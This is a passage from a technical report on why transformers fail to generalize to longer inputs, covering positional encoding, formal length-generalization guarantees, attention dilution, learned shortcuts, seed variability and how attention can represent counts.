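Urrutia and colleagues found more direct evidence that rotation speed matters in 2025, when they trained one-head models with a single chosen angle. Models with slow rotations did poorly at finding a numbered position, and their accuracy was lowest when the answer was in the middle of the input. Models with fast rotations did poorly at finding a matching symbol, and their accuracy was highest when the answer was in the middle. Plotting accuracy against the location of the answer is therefore an easy check to run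 before looking inside the model.

Large language models show a similar difference in behaviour. Urrutia and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 without reasoning on one-hop versions of the two tasks. At length 100, all three scored below 10 percent on the number task and above 65 percent on the letter task. The researchers did not examine the models' heads, so the results don't show that these models fail for the same reason.

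### Which tasks have a guarantee

The tests above diagnose one trained model at a time. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, by Huang, Yang and colleagues, asks which tasks a transformer should generalize on at all. It covers causal transformers with absolute encoding or none, and replaces ordinary training with an idealized learner:

1. For each context size n, the learner considers transformers in which shifting the whole input does not change how position affects the computation.
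2. It keeps those that match the target on every input of length up to n/2.
3. Among these, it chooses one that nearly minimizes a penalty on layers, heads, numerical precision, the size of the weights and attention between positions.

As n grows, the learner produces an infinite series of transformers. A limit transformer is a mathematical object that represents the algorithm they share. It has unlimited context and finite-precision weights, and it can add a term to each attention score that depends on the two positions. The theorem requires that position vectors repeat with a fixed period, and that the added term depend only on the distance between the positions and be zero beyond some maximum distance. A previous-token head meets the requirement on the added term, but a head that looks further back as the input grows does not.

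If a limit transformer of this kind computes the target, then for every large enough n, a learner trained on lengths up to n/2 selects a model that is correct at every length up to n. In the proof, the penalty leaves finitely many candidate algorithms, and each wrong one makes a mistake at some length. Once the training inputs are long enough to include a mistake by every wrong candidate, only correct ones remain.

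C-RASP is a small programming language for showing that a task qualifies for the guarantee. A program counts the earlier positions that meet a condition, then adds, subtracts or compares the counts. An extended version also allows conditions that repeat periodically or refer to a bounded distance, such as "the previous token is a". Every program in the extended version has a matching limit transformer, so the guarantee applies to the task the program computes.

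The guarantee covers Majority, the task of deciding whether a string has more a's than b's. The program counts the a's and the b's and compares the totals. It needs no position information, so the guarantee also holds for NoPE.

A limit transformer of the required kind can't copy arbitrary strings of every length. If the original fills the first half of the sequence and the copy fills the second, reproducing N binary symbols requires N bits of information about the first half. The paper proves that such a transformer can compute everything in the second half from only C log N bits about the first, where C does not depend on N. If C were 20, that would be about 200 bits for a string of 1,000 symbols, which is too few to distinguish all the possible strings.

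This proves that the guarantee doesn't cover copying, but a trained transformer might still succeed at it. The learner's models would have to become more complex as n grows, but they could still be right at twice the training length. The evidence for failure is experimental. Besides eight algorithmic tasks, the paper tested 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a finite-state machine can recognize. It found programs for 13 and proved that none exists for the other four. Success and failure at lengths 101 to 150 matched this division. However, the experimenters chose training settings partly by their performance at lengths up to 100, so a success shows only that at least one setting generalizes.

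The theorem also assumes a fixed set of symbols. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes an extension, C*-RASP, with a similar guarantee for vocabularies that grow.

### How long the training strings must be

The theorem guarantees that some training length is enough but doesn't specify that length. In 2025, *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* gave the first estimates of it for limit transformers. For any long string, it constructs a shorter one on which the model computes nearly the same thing. Two models that agree on all the shorter strings must then nearly agree on the longer ones.

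For one-layer models with finite precision, the sufficient length grows polynomially with the vocabulary, the period, the maximum look-back, the size of the weights and the accuracy required. The strings must also be long enough for attention to settle entirely on the top-scoring tokens. The bound on that length is 2^(p/γ), where p is the number of bits of precision and γ is the smallest gap between different attention scores. With 8 bits and a gap of 0.5, the bound is 65,536 tokens, although the paper notes that attention may settle much earlier. A separate bound for two-layer models assumes unlimited precision and allows position information only in the first layer.

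*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer et al., 2026) proves that no such formula exists for C-RASP as a whole. No algorithm can compute a sufficient training length from a program's size, even for programs with only two levels of counting. Such an algorithm could be used to decide whether any given polynomial equation has a whole-number solution, which is known to be impossible. The result also holds for transformers that round numbers everywhere except inside attention. It doesn't contradict the 2025 bounds, which cover a narrower class of models.

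If the model also rounds inside attention, a bound does exist, but it is exponential in the size of the model. Yang and colleagues show with a simple task that this is unavoidable in the worst case. A one-layer transformer with p bits of precision can accept exactly those strings that contain at least 2^p a's. With 16 bits, it rejects every string shorter than 65,536 tokens, so no training string below that length can be used to distinguish it from a transformer that always rejects.

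The number of training examples matters as well as their length. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* lowered the bound on the number needed in the worst case from doubly exponential to exponential in the size of the program. The proof works because the strings needed to tell programs apart have short descriptions, such as "a repeated 1,000 times". The bound also distinguishes tasks that C-RASP alone treats alike. It is polynomial in k for checking whether a string has more than k a's, but exponential for parity on strings with at most k a's. In experiments, transformers generalized much better on the first task.

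Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, combined length and number of examples in one bound. They assume NoPE, finite precision, a learner that finds weights fitting the training data exactly, and random strings in which every symbol is equally likely. If C is the threshold length and the alphabet has s symbols, the error on longer strings is at most proportional to

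1 / (N × a(K))

Here N is the number of training strings, K is their maximum length, and a(K) is the chance of at least C successes in K tries that each succeed with probability 1/s. With two symbols and C = 20, training at K = 20 requires about a million times as many strings as training on very long ones, while training at K = 40 requires less than twice as many.

Henry and colleagues found the same trade-off in transformers trained in the usual way, counting only the runs that fitted their training data perfectly. They also say the constants in their bounds are too large to give realistic numbers. The practical lesson is to use some of a fixed training budget for longer strings before adding more short ones. None of these results can establish that a particular model was trained on long enough strings.

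### When a better encoding does not help

If positional encoding causes these failures, a better encoding should fix them, but often it does not. In the best-known comparison, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2023) found that models without any positional encoding did surprisingly well compared with those using explicit schemes. That result is now mainly of historical interest, because later work shows that the ranking depends on the task. For example, Jerad and colleagues found that no choice of base made conventional RoPE generalize on recognizing strings of even length, or strings that repeat "ab".

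But a failed replacement only rules out that particular replacement. To recognize even length, a model must distinguish odd positions from even ones, and conventional RoPE has no rotation that repeats exactly every two positions. Changing the base did not supply this missing information. When Jerad and colleagues built rotations that do repeat with a fixed period, their models generalized on tasks of this kind, so position was the obstacle.

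Position coupling, which gives corresponding tokens the same position number, works in a similar way and has helped most when designed for arithmetic. Golowich and colleagues explain why it might help. They prove that an idealized attention head generalizes when each prediction depends on a small, fixed number of earlier tokens within a limited distance. Coupling removes the distance requirement because tokens that are far apart can share a number.

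The weakness of this reply is that a defender of the positional explanation can always propose another encoding. To make the explanation testable, the defender has to specify the missing information in advance, such as whether a position is odd or even, and predict that supplying it will fix the failure. Even if a model retrained with that information succeeds, this shows what the task requires but not why the original model failed. To find out why, researchers still have to change positions inside the original model. If its heads attend to the right tokens at every length and its answers are still wrong, positional encoding isn't the cause.

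## Testing whether attention dilution causes the failure

An attention head can give the right token the highest score at every input length and still attend to it too little, because every extra token takes some of the weight. Whether this attention dilution explains a wrong answer depends on how much weight the right token loses and whether later layers needed that weight to produce the right answer.

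### How fast the weight falls

Suppose one token's score exceeds those of n − 1 equal competitors by a margin Δ. Its weight is

e^Δ / (e^Δ + n − 1)

| Tokens n | Weight when Δ = 5 | Margin needed for a weight of one half |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.91 | 2.7 |
| 256 | 0.37 | 5.5 |
| 4,096 | 0.035 | 8.3 |

The weight is above one half only if e^Δ is greater than n − 1, so the margin has to grow roughly as log n. Each doubling of the length adds about 0.69 to the required margin. More generally, *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (Bansal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a margin of log((n − 1)(1 − ε)/ε) over every competitor guarantees a weight of at least 1 − ε. For a weight of 0.99 at 4,096 tokens, that margin is 12.9.

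In practice, competing tokens have different scores, and those that score close to the right token reduce its attention weight far more. Ten thousand tokens that each score 12 below the right one leave it a weight of 0.94, while ten tokens that each score 1 below it leave it 0.21.

If the competitors are equal and the margin is constant, 1/weight increases linearly with n, so plotting it is a quick check for pure dilution. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) fitted straight lines to 1/weight for attention on a token one, two or three places back, and they explained 91 to 94 percent of the variance. An upward bend in the plot suggests that the margin is also shrinking.

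A longer input can also contain a wrong token that scores higher than the right one. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this from dilution, because the highest score among the wrong tokens tends to rise as more are added. When a wrong token scores highest, sharper attention would give it even more weight. A researcher therefore needs to record the right token's rank as well as its attention weight.

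### What the dispersion theorem proves

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that dilution is unavoidable under common conditions. By their lemma, if the n scores all stay within a fixed range of width δ, every softmax weight lies between e^(−δ)/n and e^δ/n, so even the largest weight goes to zero as n grows.

The theorem shows that transformers meet this condition if their input tokens come from a finite vocabulary, their layers consist of continuous MLPs and softmax attention, and the head attends to the whole sequence. A finite vocabulary has finitely many starting vectors, which are therefore bounded. Continuous MLPs keep vectors bounded, and so does attention, because it only takes weighted averages. The scores therefore have limits that don't depend on length. The theorem doesn't cover heads that see only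 a fixed window of recent tokens, or heads with ALiBi, whose distance penalty lets scores fall without limit.

The theorem doesn't specify when dilution becomes severe. Veličković and colleagues ran Google's Gemma 2B on a code file of about 4,000 tokens and found that the range of scores within a head averaged 5.69 and reached 14.78. With a range of 5.69, no token can have a weight above 0.07 at 4,000 tokens, but one token could still receive more than half of the attention at up to about 2.6 million tokens if the range were 14.78.

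### Why a diluted head can still give the right answer

Suppose a head has to detect whether the letter "a" occurs in a string, and its value is 1 for "a" and 0 for every other letter. If the attention score for "a" is 5 higher than for the other letters, then at 4,096 tokens the head outputs 0.035 if the string contains one "a" and 0 if it contains none. A later MLP can separate these cases by checking whether the output exceeds 0.01. The MLP will fail if the other letters' values vary enough to hide a signal of 0.035, or if it learned a cutoff of 0.5 because the output for strings containing "a" was always near 0.9 in training.

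Veličković and colleagues prove that a one-head classifier must make errors on long enough inputs. They compare a string of b's with the same string with one b changed to an a. Once the attention weight on the a falls below numerical precision, the classifier gives both strings the same output, so it gets at least one wrong. With a score range of 5.69 and a precision of one part in a thousand, the proof guarantees an error only beyond about 300,000 tokens.

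Deeper models have more ways to recover from attention dilution. Residual connections preserve each token's own vector, and later weight matrices can amplify small differences. *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (2025) argues that normalizing the vectors after attention can have a similar effect.

### Interventions that restore the weight

Low attention weight on the right token is only correlational evidence that dilution causes the failure, so researchers need to raise the weight and see whether accuracy returns. They commonly do this in four ways.

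- **Sharpening** multiplies a trained head's scores by a constant. Doubling them in the first example raises the margin from 5 to 10 and the weight at 4,096 tokens from 0.035 to 0.84.
- **Log-length scaling** multiplies the scores by s·log n, where s is a constant. The weight becomes about 1/(1 + n^(1 − sΔ)), which no longer vanishes if sΔ is greater than 1.
- **Sparse attention** replaces softmax with a function such as α-entmax, which gives a weight of exactly zero to tokens below a threshold computed from the scores. With α = 2, scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of 1, 0 and 0, and a thousand more tokens with score 0 would change nothing.
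- **Forcing** overwrites the head's weights so that most of the attention goes to the right token. A milder version copies the weight that this token had in a matched short input.

| Change | If accuracy returns | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpen a trained head | Low weight on a top-ranked token probably caused the errors | The head may rank the wrong token first, or the error may arise later |
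| Retrain with log-length scaling or sparse attention | The change helps, but the new model may use a different procedure | Dilution is not the only obstacle, or the change was too weak |
| Force attention onto the right token | The head's attention caused the errors, through either low weight or wrong ranking | Other heads or later layers cause the errors |

Sharpening attention can fail even in a task that seems ideal for it. Veličković and colleagues trained a one-head model on sets of up to 16 items to identify which of ten classes the largest item belonged to. Accuracy was 98.6 percent at 16 items, 53.8 percent at 1,024 and 12.4 percent at 16,384, which is close to chance. Sharpening the attention at test time, by an amount that depended on how spread out the attention was, raised accuracy only to 57.7 percent at 1,024 items and 14.0 percent at 16,384. Either the sharpening was too mild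 or the head often ranked the wrong item first. The second explanation is plausible because larger random sets contain items closer in value to the maximum.

Sharpening every head is also risky, because some heads need to attend to several tokens. The same method didn't work well when applied only at test time to a Gemma 2B model fine-tuned on 30 algorithmic tasks, in which a single number often spans several tokens. Using it during fine-tuning as well improved results on nearly all the tasks.

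Bansal and colleagues tried to raise the margin by training only the query matrices for a few steps on the test input. Qwen3-4B's average scores rose by 12.6 and 14.1 points on subsets of two long-context benchmarks. New queries can change which token ranks first as well as its margin, so these gains can't be attributed to reduced dilution alone.

### Retrieval from a million tokens

In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed case for dilution. They trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to read a collection of documents and write the four-digit code of the one that answers a query. Training collections had 256 documents, and the largest test collections had 10,000, or about a million tokens. The table gives recall, the percentage of queries for which the model's top answer was right, on web-search questions (MS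 MARCO) and on questions that draw on two documents (HotpotQA).

| Model | MS MARCO, 500 documents | MS MARCO, 5,000 | MS MARCO, 10,000 | HotpotQA, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.8 | 18.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Trained with log-length scaling | 95.5 | 33.8 | 16.5 | 56.8 |
| Original with a shortlist | 96.0 | 38.2 | 18.8 | 78.5 |
| Dense retriever | 95.5 | 38.5 | 20.2 | 79.5 |

The shortlist uses attention scores from a middle layer to pick 256 documents, and later layers attend only to those. The dense retriever is a separate model that turns each document into one vector and compares it with the query's vector.

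In the layer where the original model begins to commit to an answer, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 at 500 documents to 0.01 at 10,000. The total output shrank by only about a third, so content from wrong documents had replaced content from the right one. Recall also tracked attention across models. The original model at 5,000 documents and the log-scaled model at 10,000 gave the right document almost the same median attention weight (0.018 and 0.019) and had similar recall (18.8 and 16.5 percent).

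But much of the lost weight came from a drop in the right document's score relative to the others, rather than from dilution in the strict sense. In the six heads that carried the retrieval signal, the median weight on the right document fell from 0.82 to 0.002. If the scores had kept the same distribution, 20 times as many documents would have cut the odds by a factor of 20, leaving a weight of about 0.19. Instead, the odds fell by a factor of about 2,800. At 10,000 documents, only 8 percent of queries had at least one head in that layer that ranked the right document first.

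The dense retriever's results suggest another problem with the MS MARCO figures. The retriever applies no softmax across the collection, so dilution can't explain its fall from 95.5 to 20.2 percent. The larger collections were harder. For each query, the full collection has 24 documents chosen because they resemble the right one, while a collection of 500 has an average of only about 0.25. Liu found the same confound with conflicting codes. Most of the original model's decline on MS MARCO might therefore have happened without any dilution.

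HotpotQA gives stronger evidence, because the dense retriever still reached 79.5 percent there while the original model fell to 0.5 percent. The shortlist closed nearly all of that gap without retraining. It kept the documents that scored highest in the middle layer and dropped the weak ones, so the most likely cause of the failure is the combined weight of many weak competitors. But later layers may rank the documents differently, in which case the shortlist also removed some strong competitors.

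### What sparse attention fixes

Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, trained small transformers on sequences of 64 tokens and tested them on sequences up to 1,024 times as long. They compared softmax, log-length scaling, α-entmax, and a version of α-entmax in which each head also learns how its scores should scale with length. These are the exact-match percentages:

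| Task and test length | Softmax | Log-length scaling | α-entmax | α-entmax with learned scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up values by key, 4,096 | 97.8 | 98.3 | 92.7 | 99.6 |
| Look up values by key, 65,536 | 3.0 | 26.7 | 9.3 | 95.3 |
| Reverse a sequence, 128 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.0 | 99.8 |
| Sort a sequence, 256 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 57.8 | 79.7 |
| Sort a sequence, 512 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The lookup results fit the dilution explanation well. Softmax attention remains accurate at 64 times the training length but fails at 1,024 times, where attention that is both sparse and scaled does much better. The pattern was similar in language models with 420 million parameters trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens. Their accuracy at finding a passkey in 16,000 tokens of simple filler was 0.8 percent with softmax, 75.2 percent with log-length scaling and 97.4 percent with scaled α-entmax. Plain α-entmax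 reached only 1.2 percent, so zero weights were not enough without scaling.

Dilution is a less convincing explanation for reversal. Going from 64 to 128 tokens raises the required margin by only 0.69, and log-length scaling didn't help at all. Sparse attention may have helped by changing how the model handles position. Half of the heads used ALiBi, and under α-entmax its distance penalty can reduce the attention weights on distant tokens to exactly zero, limiting the head to a window of nearby tokens. Sorting failed at eight times the training length under every method, so something other than dilution must also contribute to that failure.

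### The case against dilution as a general explanation

Models can attend to the right item and still answer wrongly. In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) gave 15 language models sequences of 24 letters and asked, at each letter, whether it matched the one N places back. Performance fell as N rose, although the sequences stayed the same length. When models missed a true match, the most important heads were attending elsewhere in only 16, 7 and 8 percent of cases for N = 2, 3 and 4.

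Gong then compared two interventions using d′, a measure of how well a model's responses separate matches from non-matches. Sharpening the three most important heads raised d′ by a median of 0.05. Halving the information about letter identity in all the other items raised it by 0.60 and helped in 42 of 43 comparisons. Most errors therefore came from other letters' content interfering with the decision, which sharpening a few heads can't remove. However, the sequences were short, so dilution could have little effect.

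Huang, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *DashAttention*, tested longer inputs. They adapted models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to 16,000 tokens, using α-entmax to choose which blocks of text to attend to. On RULER, a set of long-context tests, the 8-billion-parameter α-entmax model scored 83.6 percent, against 85.3 for one adapted with full softmax attention. When they switched the α-entmax model to full softmax attention, it scored 86.7. If dilution had been hurting these models, restoring all the competing tokens should have lowered the score. But the models had trained at this length, so the result doesn't rule out dilution on longer inputs.

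Attention can also look the same whether a model succeeds or fails, as *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) found for counting errors in five models.

### Deciding the question in one model

To test whether dilution causes a failure, a researcher can take short inputs that the model solves and lengthen them with neutral filler, so that the number of close competitors stays fixed. If the relevant head's scores keep the same distribution, the log-odds of attending to the right token should fall by about the natural log of the ratio of the new length to the old, or 2.3 for a tenfold increase. A much larger fall means that the scores have changed, possibly because of positional encoding or an earlier layer.

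The researcher next changes only the attention weights. On long inputs where the right token still ranks first, the researcher raises its weight to the short-input level and shrinks the others in proportion. On short inputs, the researcher lowers the right token's weight to the long-input level. Dilution in that head is a sufficient explanation if the first change removes the errors and the second produces them at a similar rate. If the model still fails on long inputs with the weight restored, the cause lies in another head or in how later layers use this head's output.

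## Testing whether the model learned a shortcut

A model can handle unfamiliar positions and keep attending to the right tokens, yet still fail on longer inputs because it uses the wrong procedure. This won't show up in training if that procedure gives the right answer on every training input.

### Two procedures that agree on the training data

Let f be the right procedure for a task, and let g be another procedure that gives the same output as f on every training input but a different output on some other inputs. Because the training loss depends only on a model's outputs on training inputs, a model that carries out g can reach the same loss as one that carries out f. Their results on a held-out test set can also be identical if it contains only inputs on which f and g agree.

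Suppose the task is to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s, and the training data is every string of up to four symbols. Procedure f keeps a single bit and flips it at each 1. Procedure g counts the 1s and looks up the total in a table with entries for 0 to 4. For any larger total, it answers "even".

| String | Number of 1s | Answer from f | Answer from g |
|---|---|---|---|
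| 1011 | 3 | odd | odd |
| 0010010 | 2 | even | even |
| 1101011 | 5 | odd | even |

The last two strings are equally long, so length alone doesn't determine where the procedures disagree. Of the 128 seven-symbol strings, g gets 22 wrong. Its score of 83 percent could easily suggest a mostly correct rule, but g is wrong on every seven-symbol string with five 1s. Much longer random strings almost always contain more than four 1s, so g nearly always answers "even" and scores about 50 percent.

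*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes the general problem. When many predictors do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data, the held-out score doesn't determine which one training returns. The architecture, the initial weights and the order of the data can all affect the choice.

### How much the outcome depends on the seed

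In the 2024 paper *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, researchers trained models on addition problems of up to 40 digits and tested them on problems of 100 digits. Ten runs used the same data in the same order but started from different weights. All ten reached almost zero training loss and perfect accuracy within the training range. At 100 digits, the best run got more than 98 percent of problems right, while two runs got almost none. Changing only the order of the data also changed the results, although some initial weights did about equally well in any order. Making the model ten times larger did not noticeably reduce the variation in accuracy.

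Most of the spread between runs can be explained without assuming that each run learned its own procedure. On sums this long, a run with 98 percent exact match and one with 50 percent may differ by less than one error per hundred digits. Outside the two runs with exact match near zero, more than 90 percent of the wrong sums had only one wrong digit, which looks more like an unreliable version of the right procedure than a different procedure. The two runs near zero are more likely to have learned a shortcut.

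In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) measured the spread with far more runs. For each model size, they trained 250 models to count from one given number to another and 200 to add, each from a different random seed. The counting models were trained on lengths up to 30 and tested on length 60, while the addition models were trained on lengths up to 35 and tested on length 40. At many sizes, the scores fell into two clusters, one high and one low. Exact match can exaggerate such a gap, but the two clusters remained when the researchers scored each addition by the largest loss on any of its tokens, given the correct prefix.

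On the counting task, every one-layer model, regardless of width, was nearly perfect at length 30 and failed at length 60. With two layers, about a quarter of the runs failed, and the cluster of failing runs disappeared in the largest models. The two-layer failures are therefore failures of learning, while the one-layer failures could reflect a limit on what the model can learn or on what it can express.

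These figures also help in choosing how many seeds to run. If a quarter of runs fail, there is a 24 percent chance that five runs all succeed and a 6 percent chance that ten do. A researcher who trains five models could easily see no failures and conclude that the task is safe.

Zhao and colleagues found the same clustering in a grammar task where the two rival rules are known. The model turns statements into questions, and it could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main one to the front. Both rules give the same question for "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", as they do for all the training questions. They give different questions for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", because the first auxiliary is in the clause "who doesn't sing". On sentences like this, most six-layer models scored 100 percent and some scored 0, the scores the two rules would give.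 Three-layer models clustered around 70 percent, which neither rule would give, so a model that fails has not necessarily learned a consistent wrong rule.

Seed variation is still a problem in newer designs. In *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization*, Goo, Yun and Jung (2026) trained models that combine attention with a recurrent memory to keep a running total modulo 5. After training on lengths up to 40, seven seeds averaged 69 percent at length 80, with a standard deviation of 22 points. Adding a second attention path in the top layer cut the deviation to 8 points but barely changed the average.

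*Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (2026) suggests why general procedures may be hard to find. For one-layer transformers, it calculates what share of a bounded region of weights solves a task exactly at length n. As n grows, the share stays roughly constant for reporting the first symbol and shrinks as 1/n³ for looking up an item by its index. For parity it is zero. This ranking fits earlier results on which tasks generalize. However, training doesn't pick weights at random from such a region, so the calculation can't predict how many seeds will fail.

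### Shortcuts to automata

The counting procedure g has a close relative in real models. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied how transformers simulate finite-state machines, which update a state q with each input symbol σ:

qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ)

Following this rule one step at a time takes T layers for T symbols, far more than most transformers have. Liu and colleagues call any solution whose depth grows more slowly than T a shortcut. They proved that a shortcut with depth of order log T always exists. Each symbol acts as a function from old states to new ones, and the model can combine these functions in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. Seven rounds are enough for 100 symbols. For a large class of machines, called solvable, a fixed number of layers is enough at any length if the layers can grow wider.

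A one-layer transformer can compute parity. An attention head that attends evenly to the whole string lets the MLP count the ones and determine whether the count is odd. But unless the MLP has a periodic component, it has to learn the answer for each count separately. Fewer than one in a thousand random 100-bit strings contain more than 65 ones, so training provides few examples of counts that high.

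In Liu and colleagues' experiments with 19 machines and strings of 100 symbols, the best of 20 runs always exceeded 99 percent accuracy on new strings of the same kind. When the researchers changed the proportion of 1s in the parity task, accuracy fell and was lowest for counts that were rare in training, as the counting explanation predicts. Accuracy also fell on longer strings, and randomly shifting the positions during training reduced this drop but did not eliminate it. The researchers didn't fully reverse-engineer the models, so the evidence for an internal count is mostly behavioural.

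Their use of "shortcut" differs from the one in this report. A shallow solution can be correct at every length for which it has enough layers. It is a shortcut in this report's sense only if the learned version is wrong outside the training range, such as a table of counts with missing entries. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) treats as an open question when training favours the algebraic constructions over step-by-step or pairwise ones.

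### Two procedures for tracking a state

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas looked inside models that had learned such a task. The input is a series of rearrangements of three or five objects, and the model has to give the resulting order after each one. They trained Pythia and GPT-2 models on sequences of 100 rearrangements and found two procedures in them.

The associative procedure combines neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, as in Liu and colleagues' construction, so after l layers a position can hold the combined effect of the last 2^l rearrangements.

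The parity-associative procedure first finds the parity of the final order, which is easier to compute than the order itself. Every rearrangement is equivalent to either an even or an odd number of swaps, so counting the odd rearrangements gives the parity. With three objects, this rules out three of the six possible orders. The model then uses pairwise combination to work out which of the remaining orders is right.

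Three kinds of internal evidence separated the models:

- **Probes.** In parity-associative models, a linear probe could read the parity from early layers. In associative models, it could read the parity only at the last layer or not at all.
- **Patching.** The researchers altered the first rearrangement, then restored the original activations for the first t positions at one layer. In associative models, the number of positions they had to restore grew exponentially with depth. Parity-associative models behaved the same way if the alteration left the final parity unchanged. If it changed the parity, restoring activations after the early layers brought back part of the answer but left the parity wrong.
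- **Attention.** In the three-object task, the most parity-sensitive head in a parity-associative model favoured odd rearrangements at 90.1 percent of the sequence lengths tested. The highest figure in an associative model was 3.3 percent.

Whenever a model matched the probe results for one procedure, it also matched the patching results. The researchers caution that these results are necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses the procedure, so the models may compute something more complicated that produces the same results.

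Models that learned the associative procedure generally stayed accurate on longer sequences. The researchers trained five GPT-2 models on gradually longer sequences, up to 25 rearrangements, and only the two that learned the associative procedure could then handle 50. But in their experiments on what determines which procedure a model learns, they classified models by their accuracy curves instead of repeating the internal tests, so the five-model result is weaker evidence that the internal procedure caused the difference.

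In parity-associative models, parity stayed correct at lengths where the full answer was already wrong. The second step failed first, so blaming the parity step would also be too simple. Perhaps having the parity early lets training settle on a more fragile way of finding the rest of the answer.

Changing only the order of the training data could change which procedure a model learned. Pretrained Pythia models usually learned the associative procedure, but they consistently learned the parity-associative one when they were first trained on parity alone.

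### Running the test on a new model

The first step is to write down the rival procedures precisely enough that each gives an answer for any input. Candidates can come from theory, as they did for parity, or from the model's errors. The simplest procedure is not always the shortcut. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) found in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* that two-stage sorters generalized better than single-stage ones, but single-stage models did better at finding the minimum.

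Next, the researcher looks for inputs on which the rivals disagree, preferably at lengths that occurred in training, where errors can't come from untrained positions or from extra tokens diluting attention. For copying, strings with repeated passages can distinguish a model that matches context from one that tracks position. If the task has many possible outputs, the researcher should also record which wrong answer each rival predicts. If the model repeatedly gives the wrong answer that g predicts, that is much stronger evidence for g than errors alone.

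The researcher then runs the same inputs on models trained with different seeds and reports each model's result separately, because an average of 50 percent could come from ten models that each score about 50 percent, or from five that follow f and five that follow g.

The last step is to confirm which procedure the model uses by finding an internal quantity that only one of the rival procedures uses and changing it. Suppose a parity model appears to store a separate result for each half of the string 10000110. The first half has one 1 and the second has two, so f and g both output "odd". The researcher replaces the stored result for the first half with the one from 1110, which has three 1s. Under f, the first half is still odd, so the output stays "odd". Under g, the total rises from three to five, which is beyond g's table, so the output changes to "even".

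Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) automate part of this work in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. They translate a small transformer into a program, remove every part that has little effect on its output, and accept the result if it reproduces the model's predictions on at least 90 percent of inputs. This often produced short, readable programs for models that generalized to longer inputs, but it did not succeed on models that failed to generalize. They suggest that those models rely on more entangled mechanisms. If so, some failing models have no compact g. But the method may also be less suited to those models, because it assumes that normalization layers are close to linear, which tended to hold for the models that generalized.

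### Whether the label explains anything

A sceptic can object that calling the failure a "shortcut" only renames it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) characterizes shortcut learning by good performance on narrow tests and failure on more general ones, which is the pattern the researcher set out to explain. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still lacks a unified formal definition. For any failing model, a researcher can also define the shortcut g after the fact as whatever the model does, and this g will fit every observed error.

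The objection is right about many uses of the word. "The model memorized the training lengths" doesn't predict what the model will answer at the next length, or which inputs of a familiar length it will get wrong. The label adds something only when the researcher specifies g without using the errors g is meant to explain. The counting explanation for parity meets this condition because it predicted errors on unusual counts even at a familiar length. The parity-associative procedure also predicts that, with three objects, if the parity step still works but the second step fails completely, the model should be right about a third of the time, compared with a sixth for random guessing.

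A specific rival explanation can also predict the effect of changing the training data. In the bracket-matching task of *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), counting brackets and checking their nesting both give perfect training accuracy. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) calculated which training examples affected these two solutions most differently. Those examples were strings that almost satisfied one of the rules, and retraining with a different mix of them changed the share of models that learned each rule.

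## Counting: where the count is lost

A model that answers 8 for a list of ten words may never have computed the number 10, or it may have computed it and then output a different number. These failures need different explanations and repairs, and the wrong answer alone doesn't show which one occurred. Telling them apart requires an idea of how a transformer could represent a count.

### How attention can represent a total

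Softmax attention computes a weighted average, which doesn't preserve the total. If a head attends equally to every apple in a list, and each apple has a value of 1, the output is 1 whether there are 3 apples, each weighted 1/3, or 30 apples, each weighted 1/30. If the head also attends to other tokens, its output reflects a proportion. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) derives this for strings of 0s and 1s, where the attention output depends on the two counts only through their ratio.

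In *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers*, Ouellette, Pfister and Jud (2023) trained one-layer transformers to count the cells of each colour in grids of up to 6 by 6. The standard model got 25 to 32 percent of grids right at every size tested, including 6 by 6. Without softmax and layer normalization, which rescales each vector to a standard size, the model was perfect on grids of up to 100 by 100. When layer normalization was put back in the attention part alone, accuracy was near 100 percent at 6 by 6 but fell to 81 percent at 10 by 10 and 30 percent at 15 by 15.

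A standard transformer can still recover a total if the head also attends to an anchor, a token that occurs exactly once in every input, such as the start token. If the anchor and each of k matching items get the same score, and all other tokens get a negligible weight, the anchor's weight is

1/(k + 1)

A later MLP can compute k from this weight, much as a NoPE model can compute a token's position, and the resolution likewise shrinks as k grows. Going from 10 to 11 items changes the weight by 0.0076, while going from 100 to 101 changes it by only 0.0001. When a list has more items than any training list, the MLP also has to convert weights smaller than any that occurred in training into counts.

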